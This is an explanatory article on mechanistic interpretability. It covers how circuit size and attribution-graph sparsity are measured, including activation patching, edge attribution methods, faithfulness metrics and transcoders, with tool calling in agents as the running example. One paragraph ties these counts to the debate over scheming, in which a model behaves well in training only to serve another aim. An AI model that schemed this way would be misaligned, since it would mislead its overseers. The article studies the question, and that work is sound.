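# Circuit size and attribution sparsity as measures of how localized agentic behavior is in language models

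## Why count the parts of a model that produce an agent's behavior?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behavior. One question in the field is how many parts a given behavior needs. For example, researchers want to know whether a language model relies on a few parts or thousands when it calls a tool or plans ahead, and whether training changes that number. To find out, they scramble most of the model, leave a chosen set of parts intact, and check whether the behavior survives. A behavior is more localized if a smaller set is enough to preserve it.

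Recent work on tool calling suggests that a single number may not capture how localized a behavior is. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, a tool call opens with a special marker, so the first thing the model generates shows whether it is calling a tool. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) built pairs of requests in which swapping one verb, such as "write" for "discuss", flips that first output. They then found one vector (a list of numbers) partway through the network that controls the choice. Adding it turned every "discuss"-type request in their test set into a tool call, and subtracting it stopped every call on the "write"-type requests. One vector is therefore enough to flip the decision, but when they searched for the components that could reproduce it accurately, they found that this takes computation distributed across the model.

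Tool use is a large part of what makes a language model an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) defines such an agent as one that plans a step, acts through the available tools, observes the result, and repeats. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back, but component counts cover only the model. The paper uses "plans" only to describe behavior, for outputs that would suggest planning if a human had produced them. Whether anything inside the model corresponds to a plan is a separate question, and it is harder to answer when the plan never appears in the text. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) calls this latent planning, meaning planning that happens entirely in the model's hidden activations.

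### Tokens, components and edges

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a difference of 0 means the tokens are equally likely, and a difference of 3 means one is about 20 times as likely as the other.

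Between tokens and logits sits a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description that most later work uses. Each token starts as a vector. Every layer reads that vector, computes something, and adds its result back in. The running total is the residual stream, and it works as a shared communication channel: it does no processing of its own, but everything the layers pass to one another goes through it. Leaving aside some rescaling, the final vector at any position is just a sum,

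final vector = token embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP blocks,

and a last step converts it into logits.

A component is any part of a model that an experimenter can switch or replace on its own. The usual components in this research are attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which transform the information at each position separately. Components can also be smaller, such as single neurons inside an MLP block or features that a second network has learned to pick out.

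An edge is a connection along which one component's output enters a later component's input. Since outputs add up in the residual stream, every component has an edge to every component downstream of it. GPT-2 small, an often-studied 2019 model from OpenAI, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP block each, for a total of 156 components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in the model. There are so many partly because each head takes three separate inputs from the stream (two determine which positions it attends to, and the third determines what it copies from them), and each input has its own edge from every earlier component.

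Whether a behavior depends on a few parts of a model or thousands depends on what counts as a part. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. These models had between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

### One sentence, two names

The standard example in this literature is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose it in *Interpretability in the Wild* because it has a simple solution, which is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference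 of 3.56, or odds of roughly 35 to 1.

To find the components responsible, researchers need a second sentence that is nearly the same but leads to a different answer. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer becomes "John". The first sentence is called the clean prompt and the second the corrupted prompt. Only one word differs, so any difference inside the model must come from that word.

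Activation patching then copies values from one run into the other. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the experiment for non-experts, using two prompts and three passes through the model. The first pass runs the corrupted prompt and saves the internal values. The second runs the clean prompt and records the logit difference. The third runs the clean prompt again, but replaces the output of one component, such as an attention head, with the value saved from the corrupted run. If the preference for "Mary" shrinks, that head carried something the model needed. If the preference doesn't change, either the head did not matter or another component could do the same job.

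The transplant can also go the other way, from the clean run into the corrupted one. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress that putting corrupted values into a clean run shows which components are necessary for the behavior, while putting clean values into a corrupted run shows which are sufficient to restore it. Suppose a late head works only if two earlier heads, A and B, both supply the right input. The necessity test finds both, because corrupting either one breaks the behavior, but the sufficiency test finds neither, because restoring only one doesn't bring the behavior back. If either head alone is enough, the results reverse. A researcher who runs only one of the tests can therefore miss parts of the mechanism and report too small a number.

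The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much. Swapping who gives the drink exposes the components that track who did what. Replacing all three names with unrelated ones (Alice, Bob, Charlie) exposes more components, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for confirming that a proposed set is complete. In both cases, researchers count only the components that contribute to the difference between the two prompts. They miss any component that does the same thing in both, such as one that signals that a person's name should come next, however important it is.

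A circuit is a subset of components and edges that someone proposes as sufficient for one behavior. The test is to corrupt everything outside it. If the model still prefers "Mary" about as strongly as before, the circuit is faithful, a property that researchers express as a percentage. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for IOI. The main groups match the recipe closely:

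- Duplicate token heads register that "John" has already occurred.
- S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) pass that on and steer later heads away from "John".
- Name mover heads look back at the names, land on "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference when researchers replaced the output of each of the other heads with its average over sentences with random names. The researchers left the MLP blocks intact.

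The 26 heads make up 18% of the model's 144 heads. Wang and colleagues report 1.1% because they count all pairs of a head and a token position, since a head may matter at one word and not at the next. Both figures are correct, but the second makes the circuit look much smaller. When the team knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference surprisingly fell by only 5%, because other heads that don't normally do this job took it over. Such self-repair can make an important component look dispensable.

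### Where training comes in

The IOI circuit describes one finished model. To test whether training concentrates a behavior in fewer parts, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model that its developers saved during training. Tigges and colleagues used the Pythia models, which each have 154 checkpoints, all from pretraining. Pretraining is the stage where a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and it makes up most of the model's training.

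Much of an agent's skill comes from post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses token by token, including the format of an answer or a tool call. In preference tuning, it learns from comparisons between whole responses. A popular version is direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of a better and a worse response and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse, without using a separate model to score them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

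A common algorithm for that last method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well the model should be expected to do, so that training can reward attempts that beat the estimate. GRPO drops this network and compares attempts with one another. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's advantage is

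advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If two out of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the correct ones get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This procedure doesn't determine whether the mechanism behind the answers is compact.

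The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers that release enough checkpoints for outsiders to follow a behavior through every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that went through pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, training on a further 100 billion tokens of selected material, an extension to longer texts, and then SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. One branch includes training data made specifically for calling tools. Another, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. This helps isolate the effects of reinforcement learning, which are hard to separate from those of SFT and DPO when those stages come first, as they usually do. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses released checkpoints from several model families to follow, stage by stage, how models read out their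 own internal information. One of those families, Apertus 1.5, had reinforcement learning before DPO, so the order of the stages also varies.

### Few, separate, or shared

The count is also relevant to the debate over scheming, where a model behaves well during training only because doing so serves some other aim. A model with a distinct internal goal might have a compact mechanism that many different behaviors reuse, while a model with a bundle of separately learned habits might not. Goal realists think goals are inner structures, and goal reductionists think they are just a convenient summary of many dispositions. A count of components looks like rare evidence that both could accept.

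But compactness, reuse and separateness are different properties, and they are easy to confuse.

**Localization** means that few of a model's components produce a behavior. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) studies a related idea, the extent to which a network's task can be divided into understandable sub-tasks that are each performed by a separate group of neurons. On its own, circuit size measures only localization.

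**Modularity** describes how little a group of components interacts with the rest. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes modules as groups with dense connections inside and sparse connections to the outside. Modularity in this sense can be measured from the wiring alone, but wiring is an unreliable guide to function. In the experiments of *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021), only extreme separation in the wiring led the modules to take on separate functions. A more direct test, from neuroscience, is to damage one part and see whether function A fails while function B survives, then damage another part and look for the reverse.

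In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) ran this test on small recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. For one pair of tasks in one type of network, knocking out the neurons that seemed to belong to one task damaged the other so much that the separation score was 0.00. When they looked for *combinations* of neurons instead, the score rose to 0.47. The two computations were separable, but no division of the neurons into two groups would have revealed it. A function can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be modular, which someone who only counts neurons would miss.

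**Unification** means that different tasks use the same components. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the IOI circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium with the circuit for a task in which the model reads a list of colored objects and must give the color of one of them. The two tasks shared 25 of the 32 most important heads, or 78%. The shared heads also seem to do the same job in both tasks, since many of the heads that copy the name in one copy the color in the other. Adjusting four heads to make the color circuit behave more like the IOI circuit raised accuracy on colors from 49.6% to 93.7%, which is fairly strong evidence of a common algorithm.

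Overlap alone is much weaker evidence. Li and Subramani compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, IOI and multiple-choice science questions. At the level of heads and MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, depending on how they scored the components. At the level of neurons, the gap was 29.4 or 26.8 points, so those circuits were specific to their tasks, but they barely recurred across examples of the same task. In Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, which plausibly do general work that any task depends on, and one of the three heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. If a mechanism behind an agent's behavior turns out to be small and widely shared, the first thing to check is whether unrelated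 tasks such as addition also depend on it.

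## How is the size of a circuit measured?

A circuit's size is the outcome of a search. Researchers rank a model's edges by importance, keep only the top few, and let more back in until the behavior returns. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a behavior and a number that measures it, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". For tool calling, this could be the difference between the marker that opens a tool call and the first token of an ordinary reply.
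2. Write pairs of clean and corrupted prompts.
3. Give every edge a score for how much it contributes to the difference between them.
4. Keep the k edges with the highest scores.
5. Run the clean prompt, but make every other edge carry its value from the corrupted run.
6. Measure the behavior, then return to step 4 with a larger k.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, used a version of this procedure to study how models predict whether a person or a thing should come next in a sentence. They paired prompts such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, with "The victim was blinded by the", which favors a thing. Many nouns would fit, so their score was the average logit of 400 to 450 person nouns minus the average logit of a similar number of inanimate nouns. After checks on wording, 9,532 pairs remained. Each of four models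 got the contrast right on a little under half of these, and the researchers kept only those pairs for that model, so the circuits describe only how the models succeed. They ranked the edges on 500 pairs per model and tested the circuits on the rest.

The test compares the circuit with the full model:

F(k) = (circuit score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

F(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with k edges. Suppose the full model scores 4 on the clean prompts and −4 on the corrupted ones, and circuits of 10, 50 and 200 edges score 0, 2.4 and 3.2. Their faithfulness is 4/8 = 0.5, 6.4/8 = 0.8 and 7.2/8 = 0.9. Plotting these values against k gives a faithfulness curve. The circuit size is 50 edges if the target is 80% and 200 edges if it is 85%, although an untested circuit of 60 edges might also have reached 85%.

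These percentages are easy to misread as the share of the task a circuit performs. The 10-edge circuit has a faithfulness of 0.5, but its logit difference is 0, so it favors neither answer. The 50-edge circuit favors the right answer by 11 to 1 but is only 80% faithful, because the full model favors that answer by 55 to 1.

### Ranking the edges

Everything after step 3 depends on the ranking. If a method ranks one essential edge 5,000th, the circuit will appear to need 5,000 edges. Testing every possible subset of edges is computationally infeasible, so a reported circuit size is the size of the smallest circuit that one method found. It is an upper bound, because a better method might find a smaller circuit.

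The direct way to score edges is activation patching, one edge at a time, which takes a separate run for every edge on every prompt. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) count 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about a billion parameters. ACDC, a 2023 algorithm, automates this patching but is too slow for large models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes ACDC as repeatedly removing the edges whose corruption has the smallest measured effect on the output.

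Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. It relies on gradients, which give the rate at which the score changes when an internal value moves slightly. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

effect ≈ (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (gradient of the score with respect to v's input).

This multiplies the distance the value would move by the slope at its starting point. The number of passes through the model no longer depends on the number of edges, but the slope at one point can be badly misleading. Suppose a component's output x adds x points to the score, up to a maximum of 1. If x is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, corrupting it lowers the score by 1 point. But the slope at x = 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge an attribution score of zero, a problem called saturation.

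EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces the problem by averaging the slope over several points between the two prompts:

score(u→v) = (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (1/m) · (sum of the gradients at steps 1 to m).

At step i of m, the model runs on a blend of the two prompts' token embeddings, corrupted + (i/m)(clean − corrupted). With five steps, a common choice, x passes through 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 if it moves in proportion to the blend. The slope is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4 and the estimated loss is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, close to the true loss of 1. Wu and Barez point out that with a single step, the formula reduces to EAP.

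Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG in 2024 and compared it with EAP on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Both methods found circuits whose components overlapped heavily with those earlier researchers had found by patching, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful. A circuit can evidently contain most of the right components and still fail to reproduce the model's behavior, so they argued that researchers should compare circuits by faithfulness rather than overlap.

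Gradient estimates can still be wrong for individual components. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that attribution patching underestimated the effect of one attention head in the IOI circuit by a factor of 4.4. Correcting the estimates for curvature substantially improved the resulting circuits, though not in every model and task.

### From a curve to a number

Circuit size is the smallest size at which a faithfulness curve reaches a target, and it is the simplest summary of the curve. There is no agreed target. Punzo and colleagues used 85%, while Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, used 80% for circuits that predict gender. Circuit size doesn't show whether the curve climbed steadily or jumped, or whether it dropped afterward, and changing the target can change which of two models has the smaller circuit. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent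 Way* (2026) therefore reports circuit size at several targets. It treats the area under the curve as a separate quantity because the area includes sizes at which the circuit is still far from faithful.

Areas are the basis of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up to compare methods for finding circuits. They measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and compute two scores. With k as a share of all edges,

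CPR = ∫ F(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − F(k)| dk.

CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and a perfect score of 1, and lower is better. If F always stayed between 0 and 1, CMD would equal 1 − CPR, and reporting both would be redundant.

But F can be above 1 or below 0. Some components reduce the score, such as a few heads in the IOI circuit that lower the correct name's logit, so a circuit that leaves them out can score higher than the full model. In the example above, a circuit that scores 6 has a faithfulness of 1.25. A circuit that keeps such components but leaves out the helpful ones can score lower than the corrupted run, and a score of −5.6 gives a faithfulness of −0.2.

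Extreme values also appear when the clean and corrupted scores are close together, because the formula then divides by a small number. Wu and Barez give an example from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The full model scored −0.04 on the clean question and −0.16 on the corrupted one, and a circuit scored 0.10. Its faithfulness was 2.15, although the model had barely distinguished the two questions. On another question, a circuit's faithfulness was −1.57. They propose a bounded alternative,

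NDF = 1 − min(|clean score − circuit score| / |clean score − corrupted score|, 1),

which stays between 0 and 1 and treats overshooting and undershooting alike. Both of those circuits get a 0.

Overshooting is a serious problem for CPR, because values above 1 at some sizes can make up for failure at others. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka attribution* that CPR mostly measures large circuits, because sizes between 50% and 100% of the model make up half of the area. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because its curve has to rise to 1 once the whole model is included. This emphasis on large circuits is wrong for localization, where the difference between 0.1% and 1% of a model matters much more than the difference between 60% and 70%.

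*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of summary metric can change which of two faithfulness curves scores better. It compares two curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. In the first, even the smallest circuits recovered part of the behavior, while in the second, faithfulness stayed at zero until the circuit included about 1% of the model and then rose above 1. The second curve scored higher on CPR, 1.01 to 0.94, and slightly better on CMD. When the researchers averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale and capped faithfulness at 1, the first curve scored higher, 0.76 to 0.59.

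*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes methods for correctly identifying harmful components. If a method correctly gives such a component a large negative score, and researchers rank components by absolute value, the component enters the circuit early and lowers the circuit's faithfulness.

### How good are the rankings?

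In the original MIB comparison, EAP-IG did best on average. Surprisingly, it sometimes beat exact patching. On IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, exact patching of each edge had a CMD of 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG and 0.72 for a random ranking. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it measures the effect of corrupting each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when thousands of edges are corrupted together. (EAP and EAP-IG share that second weakness.)

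Later methods improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports gains in that competition from averaging the scores of several methods and from dropping edges whose estimated effect changes sign from one sample of prompts to the next. Matryoshka attribution, from Arora and colleagues, learns a ranking by picking a random k at each training step, mostly corrupting everything outside the current top k, and adjusting the ranking so that more of the behavior survives. It took first place on the MIB leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

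A circuit that matched the model perfectly at every size would have a CPR of 1, so a score of 5.6 means a lot of overshooting. Vaidyanathan and colleagues confirmed this on the benchmark's public test data. They summed 1 − CMD over twelve combinations of model and task, and Matryoshka attribution scored 1.0 out of a possible 12, while their own method scored 9.1. But Matryoshka attribution's curve rose earlier than theirs, so part of its lead in CPR is a real advantage with small circuits.

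They also compared methods on attention heads alone, using the logarithmic scale. Taking the better version of each method, the average faithfulness score was 0.59 for exact patching, 0.53 for EAP and 0.48 for EAP-IG. So EAP-IG, which Punzo and colleagues, Veloso and Schütze, and Wu and Barez all used, is not reliably the best choice even among the older methods.

A poor ranking of edges can greatly inflate a circuit's measured size. The clearest example comes from query circuits, which are circuits for a single prompt. On astronomy questions from MMLU, Wu and Barez found that EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, or 25.9% of the model, before it beat a random selection. They then ran the search on paraphrases of each question and kept the circuit that worked best on the original. On average, 1.3% of the edges then recovered about 60% of the model's behavior on an MMLU question. This suggests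 that the ranking was much of the problem, although 60% is well short of the usual targets, and the improvement may partly reflect luck because they picked the best of many candidates.

Circuits are harder to find for single prompts, partly because there is nothing to average over. In GPT-2 small, 1,000-edge circuits for individual IOI sentences recovered less than 50% of the behavior, while one circuit of the same size for the whole task recovered about 65%. Wu and Barez think noise in the gradients cancels out over many prompts.

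### Choices that move the curve

Even with a fixed ranking, the curve depends on how researchers run the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices they must make, apart from the choice of score, and compares seven well-known studies, no two of which made the same choices.

The method described so far replaces values in the model with values from a matched prompt, which is known as counterfactual ablation. Zero ablation replaces them with zeros, which can push the model into states that never occur in normal use. Mean ablation uses an average over many prompts, which removes what varies between the prompts and keeps what they have in common. The result then depends on which prompts are averaged. In a forum post of the same title, Miller and colleagues say that the IOI circuit's faithfulness rose as they averaged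 over more prompts, and that about four prompts were enough to reproduce the original 87%. Faithfulness also varied with the order in which sentences mention the two names.

These choices can change which circuit looks better. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size, checking whether the one that answered better on new prompts also had the higher faithfulness. On a task where the model must complete a range of years with a later year, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness in 4.4% of pairs under counterfactual ablation, 6.2% under mean ablation and 53.4% under zero ablation. Their test on new prompts used counterfactual values, which favors that method, but a 53.4% error rate is still high. Among circuits that EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a fourth method had actually produced, the worse one had the higher faithfulness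 in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, even under counterfactual ablation.

According to a comment on the forum post *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a search with enough components to choose from can also zero out important ones when the resulting errors happen to cancel. This leaves a tiny circuit that gives the right answer for the wrong reason.

A circuit can be made of whole components (nodes) or individual edges. Keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing edges, and a head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 of them. MIB counts all of these edges toward the circuit's size, so circuits made of whole components score badly on it. On IOI in GPT-2 small, attribution patching had a CMD (lower is better) of 0.38 with whole components and 0.03 with edges.

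As a score for a circuit, logit difference picks up partial effects but has no upper limit. Accuracy only measures whether the right answer is ahead, so it can be nearly perfect while faithfulness is still rising. For example, Punzo and colleagues' circuit for Qwen 3 4B had 97% accuracy at 85% faithfulness. KL divergence, another option, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. *MechRL* (2026) uses it to compare the circuit's next-token predictions with the full model's, on a scale where 0 is the empty circuit and 1 is a perfect match. Because this comparison covers every token in the vocabulary, a circuit may need extra edges to match predictions that have nothing to do with the behavior. Plain EAP can't rank edges by KL divergence, because the divergence from the clean run is at its minimum on the clean run itself, which makes every gradient there zero.

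Researchers can compute F for each pair of prompts and average the results, or average the scores first and compute F once. For example, if one pair has clean, corrupted and circuit scores of 4, −4 and 3.2, and another has 0.3, 0.1 and −0.3, their F values are 0.9 and −2, which average to −0.55. Averaging the scores first gives an F of 0.83, because the second pair, which the model barely distinguishes, then has little effect on the result. Punzo and colleagues average F over pairs, and their test set includes some pairs with small gaps between the clean and corrupted scores.

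Step 5 isolates the circuit by running the model on the clean prompt and letting only the circuit carry clean information. The alternative is to restore the circuit by running the model on the corrupted prompt and inserting the circuit's clean values. Both seem to test whether the circuit is sufficient, but Miller and colleagues note that restored information can also travel through edges outside the circuit. A restored value also contains the results of all upstream computation. Inserting the clean outputs of the name mover heads can therefore bring "Mary" back even if the circuit leaves out the heads that detect the repeated "John", which makes the mechanism look smaller than it is. An isolated circuit has to include those earlier heads, or the name movers receive the wrong input. Punzo and colleagues describe their test as a restoration, so their percentages are not directly comparable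 with counts from isolated circuits.

### Testing the circuit from the other side

Punzo and colleagues found that Qwen 3 4B needed 1.74% of its edges to reach 85% faithfulness, while GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B needed between 7% and 13%. They then compared each circuit with random sets of edges of the same size, which scored 86 to 94 percentage points lower. Without this control, a high score might only mean that a circuit is large enough for almost any selection of edges to work. However, the control is a weak test for small circuits, since nearly any sensible ranking of edges should beat chance.

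A more demanding test is to corrupt the circuit and leave everything else intact. The loss, as a share of the clean-versus-corrupted difference, is

loss(k) = (clean score − score without the circuit) / (clean score − corrupted score).

In all four models, corrupting the top 20 edges eliminated more than 90% of the behavior, and corrupting other sets of 20 edges did no comparable damage. A few edges were therefore necessary, but far more were needed for sufficiency. Reporting only the 20 edges would make the behavior look much more localized than reporting the 7% to 13% that were sufficient. Punzo and colleagues also removed the circuits, searched again in what remained, and found no strong backup.

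The model has a backup mechanism for IOI, and this self-repair distorts the scores of individual heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting the backup name movers in GPT-2 small had a larger effect (0.74) than corrupting the primary ones (0.14). When they held samples of later heads at their clean values, so that those heads could not compensate, the order reversed, with effects of 1.16 for the primary heads and 0.60 for the backups. Scoring heads one at a time can therefore rank the primary heads below their backups.

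To check that a circuit is specific to its task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure how much removing it damages that task, then subtract the average damage to other tasks. In Qwen3-1.7B, on four of five tasks, removing the heads that EAP-IG ranked highest disrupted the target behavior about as much as removing those chosen by the best methods. But on three of the five tasks, the difference was negative, meaning that the removal damaged other tasks more, on average, than the target task.

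*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) adds minimality to these requirements. An ideal circuit performs as well as the full model, removing it eliminates the behavior, and it contains no redundant edges. The top-k procedure doesn't guarantee minimality. If the edge that completes a mechanism ranks 200th, all 199 edges above it count toward the circuit's size, whether or not the mechanism uses them.

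## How is sparsity measured in an attribution graph?

To build an attribution graph, researchers take one prompt and one output and split the output's score into contributions from earlier parts of the network. They keep splitting those contributions until they reach the words of the prompt. The graph is sparse if a few parts account for most of the total. Unlike measuring a circuit's size, this process doesn't involve corrupting most of the model to check whether a behavior survives.

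In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic set out the method that later work mostly follows. They developed it on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Building the graph

The neurons in an MLP block often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes a graph of neurons hard to read. The method therefore puts a transcoder in place of each MLP block. A transcoder is a second network that learns to turn the block's input into the block's output, with only a few active features in between:

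feature activations = f(W₁ · input + b₁)

estimated output = W₂ · feature activations + b₂

The function f sets most of the activations to zero, and training penalizes both feature activity and errors in the output. Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, about 88 of which are active on an average token.

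Two other parts of the model would still make the calculation nonlinear: the attention patterns, meaning how much each head attends to each position, and the normalization steps that rescale the residual stream. The method records both during a normal run on the prompt and then freezes them. Between any two features there is now only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so each edge has a simple weight:

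edge weight (s→t) = activation of s × fixed weight from s to t.

If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and its fixed weight into a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, the edge between them has a weight of 1.5. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) points out that these effects are exact if the attention patterns and normalization are held fixed, whereas EAP only estimates such effects. Attention heads are not nodes in this graph, and the edges include whatever the heads carry from one position to another.

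Transcoders only approximate the MLP blocks they replace. When the largest one replaced all the MLP blocks of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. The method therefore adds error nodes, which hold the transcoder's error at each layer and position, so that the graph matches the model's output exactly on the prompt being studied. But error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph can't show what caused them. In one example, Haiku refused a scrambled request for malware, and almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

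### Influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the ones that matter, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the edges along it. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the total over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

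and a node's influence is its entry in the output's row of B.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from a feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 75% of its input from a word in the prompt and 25% from another error node. The feature has an influence of 0.8, the word has 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the error nodes have 0.2 each.

Two scores measure how much of the computation the features account for. The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the output through features, which is 0.6 here. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence. With the output given a weight of 1, the score here is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.8) = 0.78. A path that starts at an error node counts partly toward completeness but not toward replacement. On one prompt,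 a cross-layer transcoder and a set of per-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78), but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

Pruning keeps the most influential nodes until they hold a chosen share of the total, 80% by default, and then keeps the edges that hold 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Nodes that pruning removes count as errors in both scores. For a prompt that asks the 18-layer model to complete an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report these results:

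| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The node count on a single prompt varies almost ninefold depending on the threshold, so it means little unless the threshold is given. The count also depends on how many steps the graph has, because the total counts the same influence again at every step. In the example above, the four influences add up to 1.8. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into features at the first layer.

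### Ways to count

The number of nodes or edges left after pruning is one measure of attribution sparsity. A close relative is the number of features needed to reach 50%, 80% or 90% of the attribution. The participation ratio avoids choosing a threshold:

participation ratio = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights),

where the weights are absolute values. It equals 1 if one node holds everything and N if N nodes hold equal shares. Ameisen and colleagues don't use it, but it is easy to compute from any list of influences. For two graphs with five nodes each, the measures give:

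| Measure | Weights 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Weights 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes for 50% | 1 | 3 |
| Nodes for 80% | 4 | 4 |
| Nodes for 90% | 5 | 5 |
| Participation ratio | 64/20 = 3.2 | 25/5 = 5 |

One node holds half the influence in the first graph, yet the 80% and 90% counts don't distinguish it from the second graph. The participation ratio has the opposite weakness, because large weights dominate it. If one node has a weight of 50 and fifty others have a weight of 1 each, the ratio is only 3.9, although it takes 41 nodes to reach 90% of the total weight.

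Some studies use a fixed cutoff instead of a share of influence. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) drops every edge whose absolute weight is below the cutoff, so its counts depend on the scale of the weights and aren't comparable with counts at 80% of influence. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) extends paths one step at a time and keeps only the N strongest at each length, so the graph's size partly depends on N.

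Cutoffs for individual nodes can be misleading. If we count only nodes that contribute at least 0.5% of the output, a mechanism made of 1,000 nodes that contribute 0.1% each has a count of zero, so the most spread-out mechanism has the smallest count.

### Why a sparse graph is not a small circuit

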